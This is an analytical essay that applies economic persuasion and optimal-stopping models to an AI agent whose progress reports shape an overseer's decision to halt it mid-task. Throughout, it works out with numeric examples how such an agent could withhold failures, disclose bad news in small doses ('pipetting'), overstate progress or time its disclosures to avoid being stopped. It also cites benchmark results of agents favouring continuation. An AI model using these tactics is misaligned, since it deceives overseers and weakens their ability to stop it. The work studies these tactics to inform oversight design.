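# Modeling an AI agent's progress reports as persuasion against being stopped mid-task

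## An AI agent that reports and an overseer who can stop it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself for hours or days, running commands, editing files and reporting its progress. The person who set the task, or a second system acting for that person, can usually stop the agent before it finishes. Economists have long studied situations in which one party knows more and another decides when to act, and their models of persuasion can be used to analyse the agent's reports.

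Suppose a company has an AI agent translate a large payments service from one programming language to another, which takes perhaps three days. The company has nothing it can use until the new service runs, and an engineer can learn little from the half-translated files. So the engineer reads the agent's hourly messages, in which it reports, for example, that it has converted 212 of 340 modules and worked around a problem with the date library. Each further hour costs money and delays any attempt at a different approach. The engineer is the overseer, and halting the task means ending it before it is finished. The models mostly treat a halt as irreversible.

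The agent's messages influence whether the overseer believes the migration will work, because the overseer has little else to go on. The overseer uses that belief to decide whether to let the migration continue. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) separates the technical means of interrupting an AI system from what he calls the epistemic trigger, the evidence that justifies using it. He reviewed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that roughly eighty percent involved no stop. He attributes this to a lack of legal authority or technical capacity, so the figure does not measure how often reports mislead. But he also argues that supervisors need enforceable access to the evidence that would justify a stop, and in the migration the agent writes most of that evidence.

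### Belief and the decision to halt

Suppose that on the second morning, after a run of errors, the overseer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the agent's design is sound. Bayes' rule describes how to update a prior, the belief held before some piece of news, to a posterior, the belief held after it.

Say the agent now runs an integration test which 80 percent of sound designs pass, and 20 percent of flawed ones. Out of 100 migrations in this position, 30 have a sound design and 24 of those pass; 70 have a flawed design and 14 of those pass. That makes 38 passes, of which 24 are sound:

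P(sound | pass) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

After a failure the figure is 6 out of 62, or about 10 percent.

Whether the overseer halts the task depends on the stakes and on the overseer's belief p that the migration is sound. Suppose a sound migration that runs to the end is worth 10 to the overseer, a flawed one is worth −10, and halting is worth zero. Letting the task run is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above one half. The overseer therefore halts at 30 percent or after a failure, but lets the task continue after a pass, which raises the belief above one half. After each message, the overseer chooses again whether to halt or let the task run, and this repeated choice is the stopping problem.

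In this analysis, the agent gains something from each further hour of running beyond what the overseer gains. Economists call this extra gain bias. Without it, the agent would have no reason to report anything other than what helps the overseer decide well.

### Persuading an overseer who expects it

An overseer who knows about the stake and applies Bayes' rule correctly can still be influenced, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both put the chance of guilt at 30 percent. The judge wants the just verdict, and the prosecutor wants a conviction. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which witnesses, which forensic tests) but must report its full outcome. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent of defendants. Under the prosecutor's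 best investigation, the judge convicts 60 percent, despite knowing that 70 percent are innocent and why the prosecutor designed it that way.

The same numbers apply to the migration. The agent can choose a test so lenient that all 30 sound designs pass and 30 of the 70 flawed ones pass too. After a pass, the overseer believes there is a one-half chance that the design is sound, which is just enough to let the task run because the model's tie-breaking rule favours the agent. After a failure, the overseer is certain that the design is flawed. The task therefore continues 60 times in 100, compared with 30 under a fully revealing test and none if the agent reports nothing.

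The posteriors the agent induces must average to the prior, which here means 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so a sender can split the prior into any set of posteriors with the right average. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender influences a rational receiver by choosing which information to produce and show, under a rule the receiver knows. The sender makes no false statements, but the receiver may not benefit. The judge in the example reaches the just verdict 70 percent of the time, as often as by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

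### Commitment, evidence and talk

The prosecutor's success depends on commitment, which means being bound in advance to a reporting rule. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome, so the judge can trust that a report of guilt is what the investigation found. A software project can create a similar commitment by having a server run whatever test the agent picks and post the result automatically. The agent then chooses the test but cannot hide a failure. This example is an inference from the economic model, which does not cover software. An overseer's promise to halt the agent under stated conditions is also a commitment.

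Without the commitment, the agent's reports, such as "The remaining modules look straightforward", are cheap talk, meaning statements that nobody can check and that have no direct effect on either side's payoff. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the sender knows a state between 0 and 1, the receiver wants an estimate that matches it, and the sender wants the estimate to be higher by an amount b. In equilibrium the sender can credibly convey only which of a few intervals contains the state, and each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. When b is 0.12, there are at most two intervals, split at 0.26. If the state were the quality of the agent's design, the overseer would learn at most whether the design was poor.

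Language models do not talk this way, at least in the laboratory. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the sender's position and found that in the basic versions of the game they mostly stated the true number plus b. A receiver who knows b can subtract it, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. This is only partly reassuring, because the overseer of a real task isn't told b.

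Verifiable evidence lies between the two. It consists of results that the agent can withhold but cannot fake, such as a test run that the overseer can repeat. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) summarises the classic result. When evidence is easy to provide and check, silence becomes suspicious and the truth tends to come out, but when checking is difficult, silence is ambiguous and some of the truth can stay hidden. The paper also presents a game for language models in which a message mixes checkable claims with uncheckable ones and the receiver can do only a limited amount of checking. A progress report is usually a similar mixture, such as a test log accompanied by an optimistic paragraph.

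It is debatable whether to model an AI agent's reports as cheap talk or to assume the agent can commit to a reporting policy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue for cheap talk, because a language model gives its advice after seeing the facts and cannot bind itself to an externally verified policy. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, assume that a misaligned AI does commit, and ask how much a human can still learn from it. The difference is smaller in the setting of *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026), where repeated communication partly restores commitment and a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state can do as well as a fully committed one. An agent that gains from running whether or not its design is sound is such a sender, but the setting excludes feedback, and most overseers eventually get some. Which assumption suits a given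 deployment probably depends less on the model than on the software around it and on which results reach the overseer without passing through the agent's written reports.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) ranks the three forms of communication from least to most trustworthy as cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion. The ranking makes sense if trustworthiness means that the receiver can rely on a message to mean what they think it means. It would be misleading as a guide to how much the receiver gains, as the judge's 70 percent shows.

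More basic objections appear in an undated thread on the forum LessWrong, titled *Bayesian persuasion*, in which an economist asked whether anyone had applied the framework to persuasive AI. One reply pointed out that the framework requires the expert to be truthful, while the harder problem is to get a truthful answer from an AI at all. Another noted that an AI might cause the judge to do something other than update by Bayes' rule. Cheap-talk models address the first objection because they allow any message. The second applies to all of these models, since they cover only influence through belief and would not cover an agent that flattered or exhausted its overseer into agreement.

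### News now and news later

The judge decides once. An overseer who can halt today can also halt tomorrow, and this gives information a second use.

The overseer in the earlier example believes there is a 30 percent chance that the design is sound. Letting the task run to the end with no further news is worth 3 − 7 = −4, so the overseer halts it. Now suppose a test will reveal for certain in one hour whether the design is sound, and waiting that hour lowers the payoff by 1. The overseer can wait for the result, then continue if the design is sound and halt if it is flawed. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, which is better than halting. The overseer therefore lets the task run for another hour because of the coming test, even though the belief is still 30 percent.

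Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, call this the "dual effect" of information. News changes what the receiver thinks now, and the expectation of later news makes waiting more attractive. Their leading case is a drug already on the market. The regulator can order a recall. The manufacturer would prefer the recall to come later or never, and it influences the timing through how it designs its trials and when it runs them. The case closely resembles a supervised migration, with the manufacturer as the agent and the recall as the halt.

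A promise of later news keeps the overseer waiting only if the overseer expects the agent, when the time comes, to show something useful enough to justify the wait. Suppose the lenient test replaced the revealing one in the example. After an hour, the overseer would either be certain that the design is flawed, and halt, or hold a belief of one half, at which continuing is worth nothing. Waiting would bring no benefit to offset the cost of the hour, so the overseer would halt at once. The difficulty compounds over a long task because, as Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2026) observe in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, the incentive to wait today depends on the information promised for tomorrow, which depends in turn on what is promised for the day after.

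Orlov and colleagues use "principal" for the party who decides when to stop and "agent" for the one who supplies information, while Koh and colleagues use the two words the other way round. Here "agent" always means the AI system that does the task and writes the reports, and "overseer" means the party who reads them and can halt the system.

### What the model should predict, and whether it needs intent

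Applied to a long task, a model of this kind should yield predictions about three sorts of behaviour. The agent may disclose results selectively, choosing which to report and when. It may overstate how close it is to finishing, for example by reporting "two hours left" all afternoon. It may also use sunk costs, meaning work already done that cannot be recovered, to keep the task going.

The model can apply even if the agent doesn't intend to persuade anyone. It requires only that the agent's reports vary with its stake as they would if someone had chosen them to serve that stake. Training can produce this pattern by favouring reports after which tasks keep running. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models, with a reward that grew as a receiver model's stated opinion moved toward the side they argued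 for. The trained models became markedly more persuasive, and the skill carried over to other receivers. This result supports the point only by analogy, because the tasks were debates about opinions and the prompt stated the trained models' payoff.

Whether present agents have a stake in continuing is a separate question. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, includes points where a prerequisite has failed and the agent should stop. Even when the instructions counted a justified stop as completing the task, 12 of 13 agents scored 50 percent or lower on those points. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, improved from 23 to 79 percent under those instructions, but its accuracy at points where it should have continued fell from 82 to 67 percent. These agents behaved as if they favoured continuing. However, the benchmark tested their own decisions to stop, and an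 agent may continue out of poor judgement and still report candidly.

### Whether anyone has solved this game

A limited search in October 2026 found no paper that solves the stopping game for an AI agent whose progress reports shape an overseer's decision to halt. Of several related papers, the closest in form is *Incentive compatibility in sender-receiver stopping games* (2020), where the receiver may end the game in any period, but its model is general and does not address a particular task or AI system. Yachbes and Tardos model an AI sender and a human receiver, but the receiver guesses a string of bits once and has no task to halt.

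The other related models build on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which an AI chooses between acting, shutting itself down and letting a human decide whether to switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the AI and the human each only part of the relevant information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice over many steps. At each step, the AI either acts or asks, and the human can switch it off only if it asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on both sides, and the human again cannot override the AI once it acts. By contrast, the engineer watching the migration can step in whether or not the agent asks.

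An account of mid-task reporting therefore has to combine economic theory with off-switch theory. Economists have developed theories of disclosure and stopping for drug makers, regulators and managers, while off-switch theory offers reasons why an AI might accept or avoid a human's decision. Applying the economic theory to a software agent is an inference, and it can fail wherever the agent's stake, its means of commitment or the overseer's reasoning differs from what the economists assumed.

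## Setting up the model

The migration serves as a running example, with simple numbers. Suppose the overseer now knows that the agent's design is sound but not how long the rest of the work will take. Completing the migration is worth 10 to the overseer, and each further hour of work reduces the overseer's payoff by 1. A short task needs 5 more hours and a long one needs 13. The overseer thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the task is long, and the agent knows which it is. A halt ends the task permanently and is worth 0.

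Four benchmarks follow:

- Finishing a short task yields 10 − 5 = 5.
- Finishing a long task yields 10 − 13 = −3.
- Without information, letting the task run yields 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1, so the overseer halts it and gets 0.
- With full information, the overseer finishes short tasks and halts long ones, which yields 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 0 = 1.25.

An uninformed overseer gains nothing by planning to wait five hours and halt the task if it is unfinished. By then a long task needs only 8 more hours for a result worth 10, so the overseer would let it finish, and the value of starting is still −1. If q is the chance that the task is long, letting it run is worth 5(1 − q) − 3q, which is zero when q is 0.625. An agent that wants the task to continue therefore has to lower the overseer's estimate of q from 0.75 to 0.625.

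### What is hidden

Treating the task's length as the hidden variable suits a task like this one, where tests will show when the work is finished and each hour brings the reward closer. *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies an informed party, such as a manager, who knows how difficult a task is, while a worker decides whether to continue. An AI agent does the work and knows its length, but the overseer bears the hourly cost and decides whether the work continues, and so takes the worker's place in the model.

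Hidden quality suits research or design work, where time spent on a flawed idea produces no progress. The agent may not know the quality at the start either, and may learn it only as results come in. Hidden harm fits better when running the task can do damage, for instance if the agent may be corrupting customer records. A delay in stopping the agent then does more damage if the task is in fact harmful, as with the drug already on the market in the model by Orlov and colleagues.

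It is doubtful that an AI agent knows how long its task will take. For this kind of problem, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest defining the hidden state as the best information the sender could obtain. "Short" and "long" then refer to the agent's best estimate of the task's length. If the agent candidly reports an estimate that turns out to be wrong, it has made a mistake but has not tried to persuade anyone.

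### The agent's stake in continuing

A simple model of the agent's stake gives it the overseer's payoff plus an extra amount b for each hour it runs. Finishing a task that takes h hours is then worth 10 + (b − 1)h to the agent. For a long task this is 13b − 3, which is positive once b exceeds about 0.23. If b is lower than that, the agent would also prefer to halt a long task and has no reason to mislead anyone. If b is above 1, the agent prefers long tasks to short ones, because it gains more from each hour than the overseer loses. Developers don't normally write such a number into an agent, so b summarises whatever preferences training produced, and an analyst would have to estimate it from behaviour.

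The stake can also take other forms. In *Accelerator and Brake*, Chen and Liu (2026) model an informed party who wants the work to run to a certain point and then stop, because more effort may lead to a dead end. The best plan uses at most two disclosures, an early one that encourages the other side to continue and a later one that persuades it to stop. An AI agent that must divide a fixed computing budget among several tasks might have such preferences.

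The agent's best reporting strategy also depends on whether it cares only about running time or about the overseer's verdict on the work as well. Koh and colleagues show that a sender who cares only about time can do no better than to reveal the whole truth after a delay. A sender who also wants a favourable verdict faces a trade-off, because the information that makes waiting worthwhile for the overseer can also make the verdict less favourable.

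### Whether the overseer can check reports

The overseer can check a count of converted modules immediately, but can check a forecast such as "five hours left" only later, against the time that has passed. To see the difference this makes, suppose the agent sends one report at the start and b is above 0.23.

If the report is cheap talk, the agent describes every task as short, so the overseer learns nothing, halts the task and gets 0. If the agent can instead prove that a short task is short, perhaps with a list of the remaining modules and conversion times that the overseer can reproduce, it provides the proof whenever it has one. The overseer therefore infers from a missing proof that the task is long, and gets the full 1.25.

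An agent can do better for itself by committing to a reporting rule. Its best rule is to report "short" for every short task and for five in nine long ones. Out of 100 tasks, 25 are short and 75 are long, so the agent reports "short" for all 25 short tasks and about 42 long ones. A task reported as short then has a 62.5 percent chance of being long, just low enough for the overseer to let it continue. About 67 tasks continue, and the overseer's gains on the short ones exactly offset its losses on the long ones. An agent that could withhold evidence but not fake it could get the same result by staying silent in those 67 cases and proving that the task is long in the other 33.

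Commitment therefore increases the information that reaches the overseer when reports are uncheckable and reduces it when they are verifiable. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, derived this pattern and tested it on human subjects, who responded in the predicted directions. In theory, full commitment makes the two settings equally informative, but the subjects conveyed more when information was verifiable. The paper attributes much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment. It seems to follow that a fixed reporting rule does not by itself protect the overseer of an AI agent. In the running example with verifiable evidence, the overseer loses the whole 1.25 when the agent commits.

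An analyst usually has to decide whether the agent is committed. The model has two actions, halting and continuing. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) finds that, with two actions and many possible states, commitment is worthless to the sender in only about a quarter of all possible combinations of sender and receiver preferences.

### What commitment means for an AI

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats AI developers as the parties that commit. A developer fixes the weights of a model version and deploys it, which determines how the model will continue any conversation. The same weights may then produce progress reports in thousands of runs. Across those runs, the agent's reporting resembles a rule that someone chose before any of the tasks began.

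Commitment in the economic sense means following a rule even when another message would serve the agent better. Fixed weights don't guarantee this. A chess program doesn't change between games, but it still looks for the best move in each position. Similarly, an agent has no commitment if it works out in each run which words will keep that run going. It comes closer to commitment if training has given it a stable habit, such as listing every failed test, and it keeps to the habit even when the list is likely to get the task halted.

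Many agents may fall somewhere between these cases. In the model by Fréchette and colleagues, the sender's message follows an announced rule with some probability, and otherwise the sender chooses it privately after learning the facts. Suppose the migration agent always describes the task as short when it chooses freely. If it follows its rule in fewer than four runs out of nine, "short" is too unreliable to change the overseer's decision, and the overseer halts every task. If it follows the rule more often, a sufficiently honest rule can make up for the free choices, and the agent still gets 67 tasks in 100 to continue.

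Developers can also create commitment outside the model, for example with the server that posts every test result. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a similar arrangement for clinical trials, where researchers must register the design before they enrol patients. The persuasion model is still useful where commitment is unrealistic, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain. In the running example, a Bayesian overseer will let at most 67 tasks in 100 run, whatever the agent reports at the start.

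A long task also raises the question of whether the agent must commit to all its future reports. Koh and colleagues prove that a sender who controls all the information from the start needs to commit only to its next moment's reports, because it can release information gradually so that it never has a reason to depart from its original plan. This argument can fail when the sender learns things along the way, since it may not yet have the information it would need to release. The agent therefore needs less commitment when it is hiding the task's length, which it knows from the start, than when it is hiding quality, which it discovers during the work. Orlov and colleagues find that a strongly biased sender without long-term commitment turns to pipetting, which means releasing just enough bad news, with just enough probability, that the receiver doesn't act when it hears nothing.

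### When the overseer doesn't know the policy

A serious objection to the persuasion model is that overseers rarely know the agent's reporting policy. The weights are fixed, but few people could infer the policy from them. The policy can also change with a new version or a different prompt, and one engineer may see only a handful of runs. Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows the conversation rule of every AI involved, but most users know much less than that.

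Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, require less commitment from the sender. In their model, the receiver sees only how often the sender uses each message, as an employer might see a university's grade distribution without knowing how it graded each student. The sender can secretly swap cases between messages as long as the overall frequencies stay the same. A disclosure policy is credible if no such swap benefits the sender.

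Suppose the overseer's records of the migration show that the agent reports "short" for 67 tasks in 100. The agent could report one more long task as "short" and one short task as "long" without changing the total. This swap replaces a 5-hour run with a 13-hour run, which benefits the agent only if b is above 1. If b is 1 or less, the agent has no reason to depart from its best rule, and the persuasion model applies even though the overseer has never seen the rule. If b is above 1, the agent is like the used-car dealer in Lin and Liu's main example, who is more eager to sell bad cars than good ones. No informative policy is then credible, and the overseer halts every task.

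Real overseers may be able to record more than frequencies. If the agent reports a task as short and it runs for 13 hours, they can tell that the report was false. An organisation could therefore detect the swaps by comparing reports with durations across many runs. It would still not learn how long the halted tasks would have taken, and it would have no such record for a newly released agent.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) relaxes a different part of the assumption. The sender can repeat an experiment and choose which single outcome to disclose, and a suitably designed experiment gives the same result as full commitment. An agent that runs a flaky test several times and attaches one log to its report is in a similar position, so persuasion may not require a binding rule about what to disclose.

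### How much a misaligned agent leaves the human

In the model by Yachbes and Tardos, the state of the world is a string of n bits. The misaligned AI sees the whole string and sends a signal according to a rule the human knows. The human then guesses every bit and scores one point for each correct guess, while the AI scores one point for each bit the human guesses to be 1. In a software project, each bit might record whether a particular component works, and the AI would want the human to think it works whether or not it does.

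Let R₀ be the score the human expects from prior beliefs alone. Among the signalling rules that are best for the AI, let R_max be the highest expected score for the human. The main theorem is

R_max ≤ (n + R₀) / 2.

The human's score can thus rise at most halfway from the prior score to a perfect one. Since guessing from the prior gets at least half the bits right on average, R_max is at most 1.5 times R₀.

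The proof uses the fact that the AI's and the human's scores on each bit add up to at most 1 if the bit's true value is 0 and at most 2 if it is 1, so a higher score for the AI lowers the most the human can score. The AI can guarantee itself a minimum score by drawing a second string at random from the prior and showing both strings without revealing which is real. Wherever either string has a 1, the human considers a 1 at least as likely as a 0 and can be led to guess 1. The AI's minimum score determines the upper limit on the human's score.

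The theorem limits how much the human can benefit but doesn't guarantee any benefit, even though the paper's title refers to alignment guarantees. The only lower bound on the human's expected score is R₀, because a human who knows the rule and updates correctly can't do worse on average than by ignoring the signal. When the bits are statistically independent, the human gains nothing. The example of the judge who gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation is the one-bit case. Dependence between the bits can help the human. In a six-bit example, the human's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9 under a rule that is best for the AI.

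This result is of limited use to the overseer of a long task because it assumes a one-shot setting, where the human loses nothing by waiting and the AI can't use a promise of later news to delay the human's decision. When Koh and colleagues add time, the overseer's prospects are worse. If the sender always gains from delay and controls all the information, its best plan leaves the receiver with exactly the payoff of deciding immediately without information. In the migration example, that payoff is 0, whatever the agent reveals along the way.

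### The overseer's commitment and scepticism

An overseer with a stop button decides every hour whether to let the task continue, so they can't credibly threaten to halt one that has become worth finishing. A time limit that the overseer can't raise during the run is a commitment. With a five-hour limit, the software would end a long task that still had 8 hours of work remaining, even if the overseer would by then prefer to finish it. Assuming no commitment is the safer default, because people who set limits can usually extend them. A binding limit may change how the agent reports, so commitment can also serve as a design tool. The limit could also be a soft deadline, after which a task without reported progress ends at a random time.

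The calculations so far assume an overseer who knows the agent's motives and discounts its reports accordingly. If the overseer believes every report, the agent describes all 100 tasks as short and all of them run. The overseer then loses 1 per task on average, whereas a sceptical overseer never does worse than 0. Earlier experiments reviewed by Fréchette and colleagues suggest that people fall between these extremes. Receivers of cheap talk tended to be too trusting, and receivers of verifiable evidence were not suspicious enough when the sender stayed silent. An automated overseer may make different mistakes, so its scepticism needs separate testing.

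Collina and colleagues study a user who is closer to fully rational. She reports her beliefs honestly and tends to choose better actions, though not always the best one. She can still do nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, but only if she consults several AIs, a weighted combination of their goals comes close to her own, and their information meets certain conditions. An engineer with only one migration agent therefore can't rely on this result.

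The table shows which kind of model goes with each of the main combinations of assumptions. The hidden variable and the agent's stake determine the payoffs within each model. The last column gives the result of one report at the start of the running example, with b above 0.23.

| Can the overseer check reports? | Is the agent committed? | Is the overseer committed? | Does the overseer discount motives? | Kind of model | Result in the running example |
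|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | Cheap talk | No task runs; overseer gets 0 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Disclosure of verifiable evidence | Short tasks run; overseer gets 1.25 |
| Yes or no | Yes | No | Yes | Bayesian persuasion. Over time: Ely and Szydlowski for hidden length, Orlov and colleagues for hidden quality or harm, Chen and Liu for an agent that wants to stop at a certain point | 67 tasks in 100 run; overseer gets 0 |
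| No | In some runs | No | Yes | Partial commitment, as in Fréchette and colleagues | 67 in 100 run if the agent follows its rule in at least four runs out of nine, otherwise none; overseer gets 0 |
| No | Only to message frequencies | No | Yes | Credible persuasion, as in Lin and Liu | 67 in 100 run if b is at most 1, otherwise none; overseer gets 0 |
| Yes or no | No | Yes | Yes | Mechanism design, in which the overseer fixes a halting rule and the agent responds | Depends on the halting rule |
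| Yes or no | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leader and follower, in which the order of commitment matters | Depends on who commits first |
| No | Yes or no | No | No | Persuasion of a credulous receiver | All tasks run; overseer gets −1 |

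## Predicting which results the agent discloses and when

In the running example, an agent that can prove when a task is short hides nothing, because the overseer takes a missing proof as a sign that the task is long. This assumes the agent always has the proof. In practice, an agent may be silent because it has not yet written the integration test or is still running it.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

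Ronald Dye analysed this situation in 1985 for managers who may or may not hold news about their firm, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended his model in 1988. To apply it to the migration, let q be the chance that the work is flawed and p the chance that the agent has a conclusive test result. The agent shows a pass and hides a failure. The overseer then hears nothing from any flawed migration, nor from the sound ones that have no result yet, so

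P(flawed | silence) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

Suppose q is 0.4 and the overseer halts when the chance of a flaw exceeds 0.5. The formula gives exactly 0.5 when p is 1/3. Out of 100 migrations, 60 are sound, and 20 of those come with proof. The agent stays silent about the other 40 sound ones and all 40 flawed ones, and the overseer lets all 100 run. Withholding works for the agent only while p is at most 1/3.

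If p is 1/2, the agent stays silent about 40 flawed migrations and 30 sound ones. The chance of a flaw after silence is 57 percent, so the overseer halts all 70 and only the 30 proven sound continue. The agent would do better if it could not hide failures. The overseer would halt the 20 migrations with a proven flaw and let the other 80 run, since silence would no longer suggest a hidden failure. If a sound migration is worth 1 and a flawed one −1, the overseer's average payoff would also rise, from 0.3 to 0.4. A server that posts every test result automatically could benefit both the agent and the overseer.

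The excuse weakens with time, because the test is more likely to have finished. If a result that has not yet arrived has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each hour, silence raises the chance of a flaw to 48 percent after three hours and just over 50 percent after four. An overseer who acts on their current belief halts the task at four hours. Applied to AI agents, the model predicts that an agent discloses good results as soon as it has them and never discloses bad ones.

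### Releasing bad news to prevent a halt

An agent that benefits from continuing may still volunteer bad news. Suppose for now that the agent chooses how revealing a test is but cannot hide the outcome. Continuing is again worth 1 if the work is sound and −1 if it is flawed, and halting is worth 0. A build has just failed on the company's server, where the overseer can see it. This raises the chance of a flaw to 0.6, so the overseer will halt if the agent adds nothing.

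The agent's best response is a test that exposes an existing flaw with probability 1/3 and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 migrations in this position, 60 are flawed and the test exposes 20 of them. Half of the remaining 80 are flawed, so the overseer is indifferent and, by the usual tie-breaking rule, lets them run. Pipetting therefore cuts the chance of a halt from 1 to 0.2.

This leaves the overseer no better off than halting every migration, because the 40 sound migrations that continue are worth 40 in total and the 40 flawed ones that continue are worth −40. Full disclosure would let the overseer continue only the sound ones, for an average of 0.4 across all migrations. If the server later reports another problem of the same weight, the agent accepts another one-in-five chance of a halt. Between such reports, the agent runs no tests that could reveal whether the migration is flawed,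 because the overseer is already letting the task continue and a test could only make a halt more likely.

An agent that sometimes reports its own failures is not necessarily candid. The timing of its reports is more informative. For example, a pipetting agent trying to avoid being stopped discloses a flaw when the overseer has just learned of trouble elsewhere and is about to halt the task, but stays quiet about flaws that only it could have found.

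### Halting as an option

Orlov and colleagues develop this logic in continuous time. Their receiver holds an option to take one irreversible action at any moment, which in the recall case corresponds to a halt. Measured against letting the task run for ever, halting at time t is worth

θX − I,

discounted back to the start at rate r. X is a public state that both sides can watch. It moves randomly and carries no information about quality. In the migration it might be the volume of customer payments passing through the new service, which determines how much harm a flaw can do. The hidden quality θ is 1 if the work is flawed and 0 if it is sound, and neither side knows it at first. I is the cost of halting, and the two sides bear different costs: I_O for the overseer and I_A for the agent. The agent's stake in continuing makes I_A the larger.

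The autarky threshold is the level of X at which a player would halt if the agent never disclosed anything. For an overseer who puts the chance of a flaw at y, it is

x_O(y) = β/(β − 1) × I_O / y,

where β is a number above 1 that depends on the discount rate and on the trend and volatility of X. Halting breaks even at X = I_O / y, but the overseer waits for a higher level because X may fall again and a halt cannot be undone. The agent's own threshold has the same form with I_A in place of I_O.

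Suppose β = 2, I_O = 1 and I_A = 2. The overseer would then halt a task known to be flawed when X reaches 2, while the agent would prefer to wait until X reaches 4. If y = 0.9, the overseer's autarky threshold is 2.22.

The equilibrium depends on whether the overseer can be patient enough to wait for X = 4. When X gets there, even the agent wants a flawed task halted, so it discloses everything without any prior commitment. Consider an overseer who puts the chance of a flaw at 0.75 and whose autarky threshold is therefore 2.67. Halting there is worth 0.75 × 2.67 − 1 = 1. Waiting for the disclosure is worth 0.75 × (2.67/4)² × (4 − 1), which is also 1, the squared term being the expected discount for the time X takes to reach 4. A less suspicious overseer prefers to wait, and a more suspicious one does not. The model therefore has four regions:

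| State of the task | What the agent does | What the overseer does | Does the overseer gain from the agent's information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at 4 or above | Discloses whether the work is flawed | Halts if it is flawed | Yes |
| X below 4, chance of a flaw below 0.75 | Discloses nothing | Waits for X to reach 4 | Yes |
| X up to 2.67, chance of a flaw above 0.75 | Pipets each time X reaches the overseer's autarky threshold | Halts if the agent reveals a flaw | No |
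| X between 2.67 and 4, chance of a flaw above 0.75 | Sends one signal at once, which either reveals a flaw or lowers its chance to 0.75 | Halts if the signal reveals a flaw, otherwise waits for X to reach 4 | Slightly |

If a task starts with X at 2 and a 0.9 chance of a flaw, the agent is silent until X reaches 2.22. As X rises further, the agent discloses bad news with small probabilities, and each time it discloses none, the overseer becomes slightly less worried. By the time X reaches 2.67, the agent has exposed two-thirds of the flawed tasks, and the overseer puts the chance of a flaw in any task not yet exposed at 0.75. The agent then discloses nothing until X reaches 4.

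An AI agent may know from the start that its work is flawed. Orlov and colleagues find that the same disclosures remain an equilibrium when the agent knows the quality of its work and can still run credible tests, given reasonable assumptions about how the overseer would interpret a deviation. The pattern also holds, with minor changes, when the public state reveals something about quality, as the failed build above does.

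### Why an agent with commitment would delay instead

If the agent could commit to a disclosure plan in advance, it would delay disclosure instead of pipetting. In the same example, its best plan is to stay silent until X reaches 2.92 and then disclose everything. This gives the agent a payoff of 0.39, compared with 0.30 for pipetting followed by disclosure at X = 4, and 0 for disclosing nothing. The overseer gets 0.81 in all three cases.

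A full disclosure at X = 2.92 improves the overseer's decision enough to justify the delay. Pipetting never improves the decision, because after each release the overseer either knows of a flaw and halts, or is indifferent between halting and waiting, so halting at once would have done just as well. With pipetting, the agent gets more running time only by letting some flawed tasks be halted much earlier than it would like.

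The agent would not carry out the better plan, because when X reaches 2.92 it would still prefer its flawed tasks to run until X reaches 4. An overseer who foresees this has no reason to wait past 2.22, so the agent has to fall back on pipetting. Without commitment, delay is credible only until the point where the agent itself wants a flawed task to end.

### When the overseer gains

If the chance of a flaw is 0.6 and X is again 2, an overseer deciding alone would halt when X reached 3.33, for a payoff of 0.36. In equilibrium, the overseer waits until X reaches 4, learns the truth and gets 0.45, compared with 0.60 if it learned the truth immediately. Both sides benefit because the agent's preferred date is close enough to the overseer's for the wait to be worthwhile.

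Whether a stake counts as small therefore depends on the overseer's suspicion. When I_A is 1.5, the overseer is willing to wait for the agent's disclosure if the chance of a flaw is below 0.89. When I_A is 5, the chance must be below 0.36. Orlov and colleagues show that the range in which the overseer will wait also widens when the hidden information matters more to the decision. When one of the two possible qualities is harmless, as here, the range also widens as X becomes more volatile, because X then reaches the agent's threshold sooner.

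In the drug case, this produces two kinds of recall. A manufacturer whose product seems safe eventually runs a decisive test and voluntarily recalls the product if the test finds a problem. If the regulator already suspects the product, test results lead to recalls that the manufacturer opposes. Similarly, an AI agent with a moderate stake would probably recommend its own halt mainly on tasks that the overseer thought were going well, and later than the overseer would have chosen. Earlier in such a task, it would favour tests with little chance of finding anything. Drug companies can make later tests credible by handing them to outside contractors, and an overseer could similarly require the agent to follow a test schedule.

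A developer could also reduce the agent's stake by rewarding justified halts during training. Orlov and colleagues show that a principal who could pay the agent a bonus for the irreversible action would choose to pay nothing, but that result probably doesn't carry over to AI. The principal in their model pays the bonus out of her own payoff, which a developer doesn't do when rewarding an agent in training.

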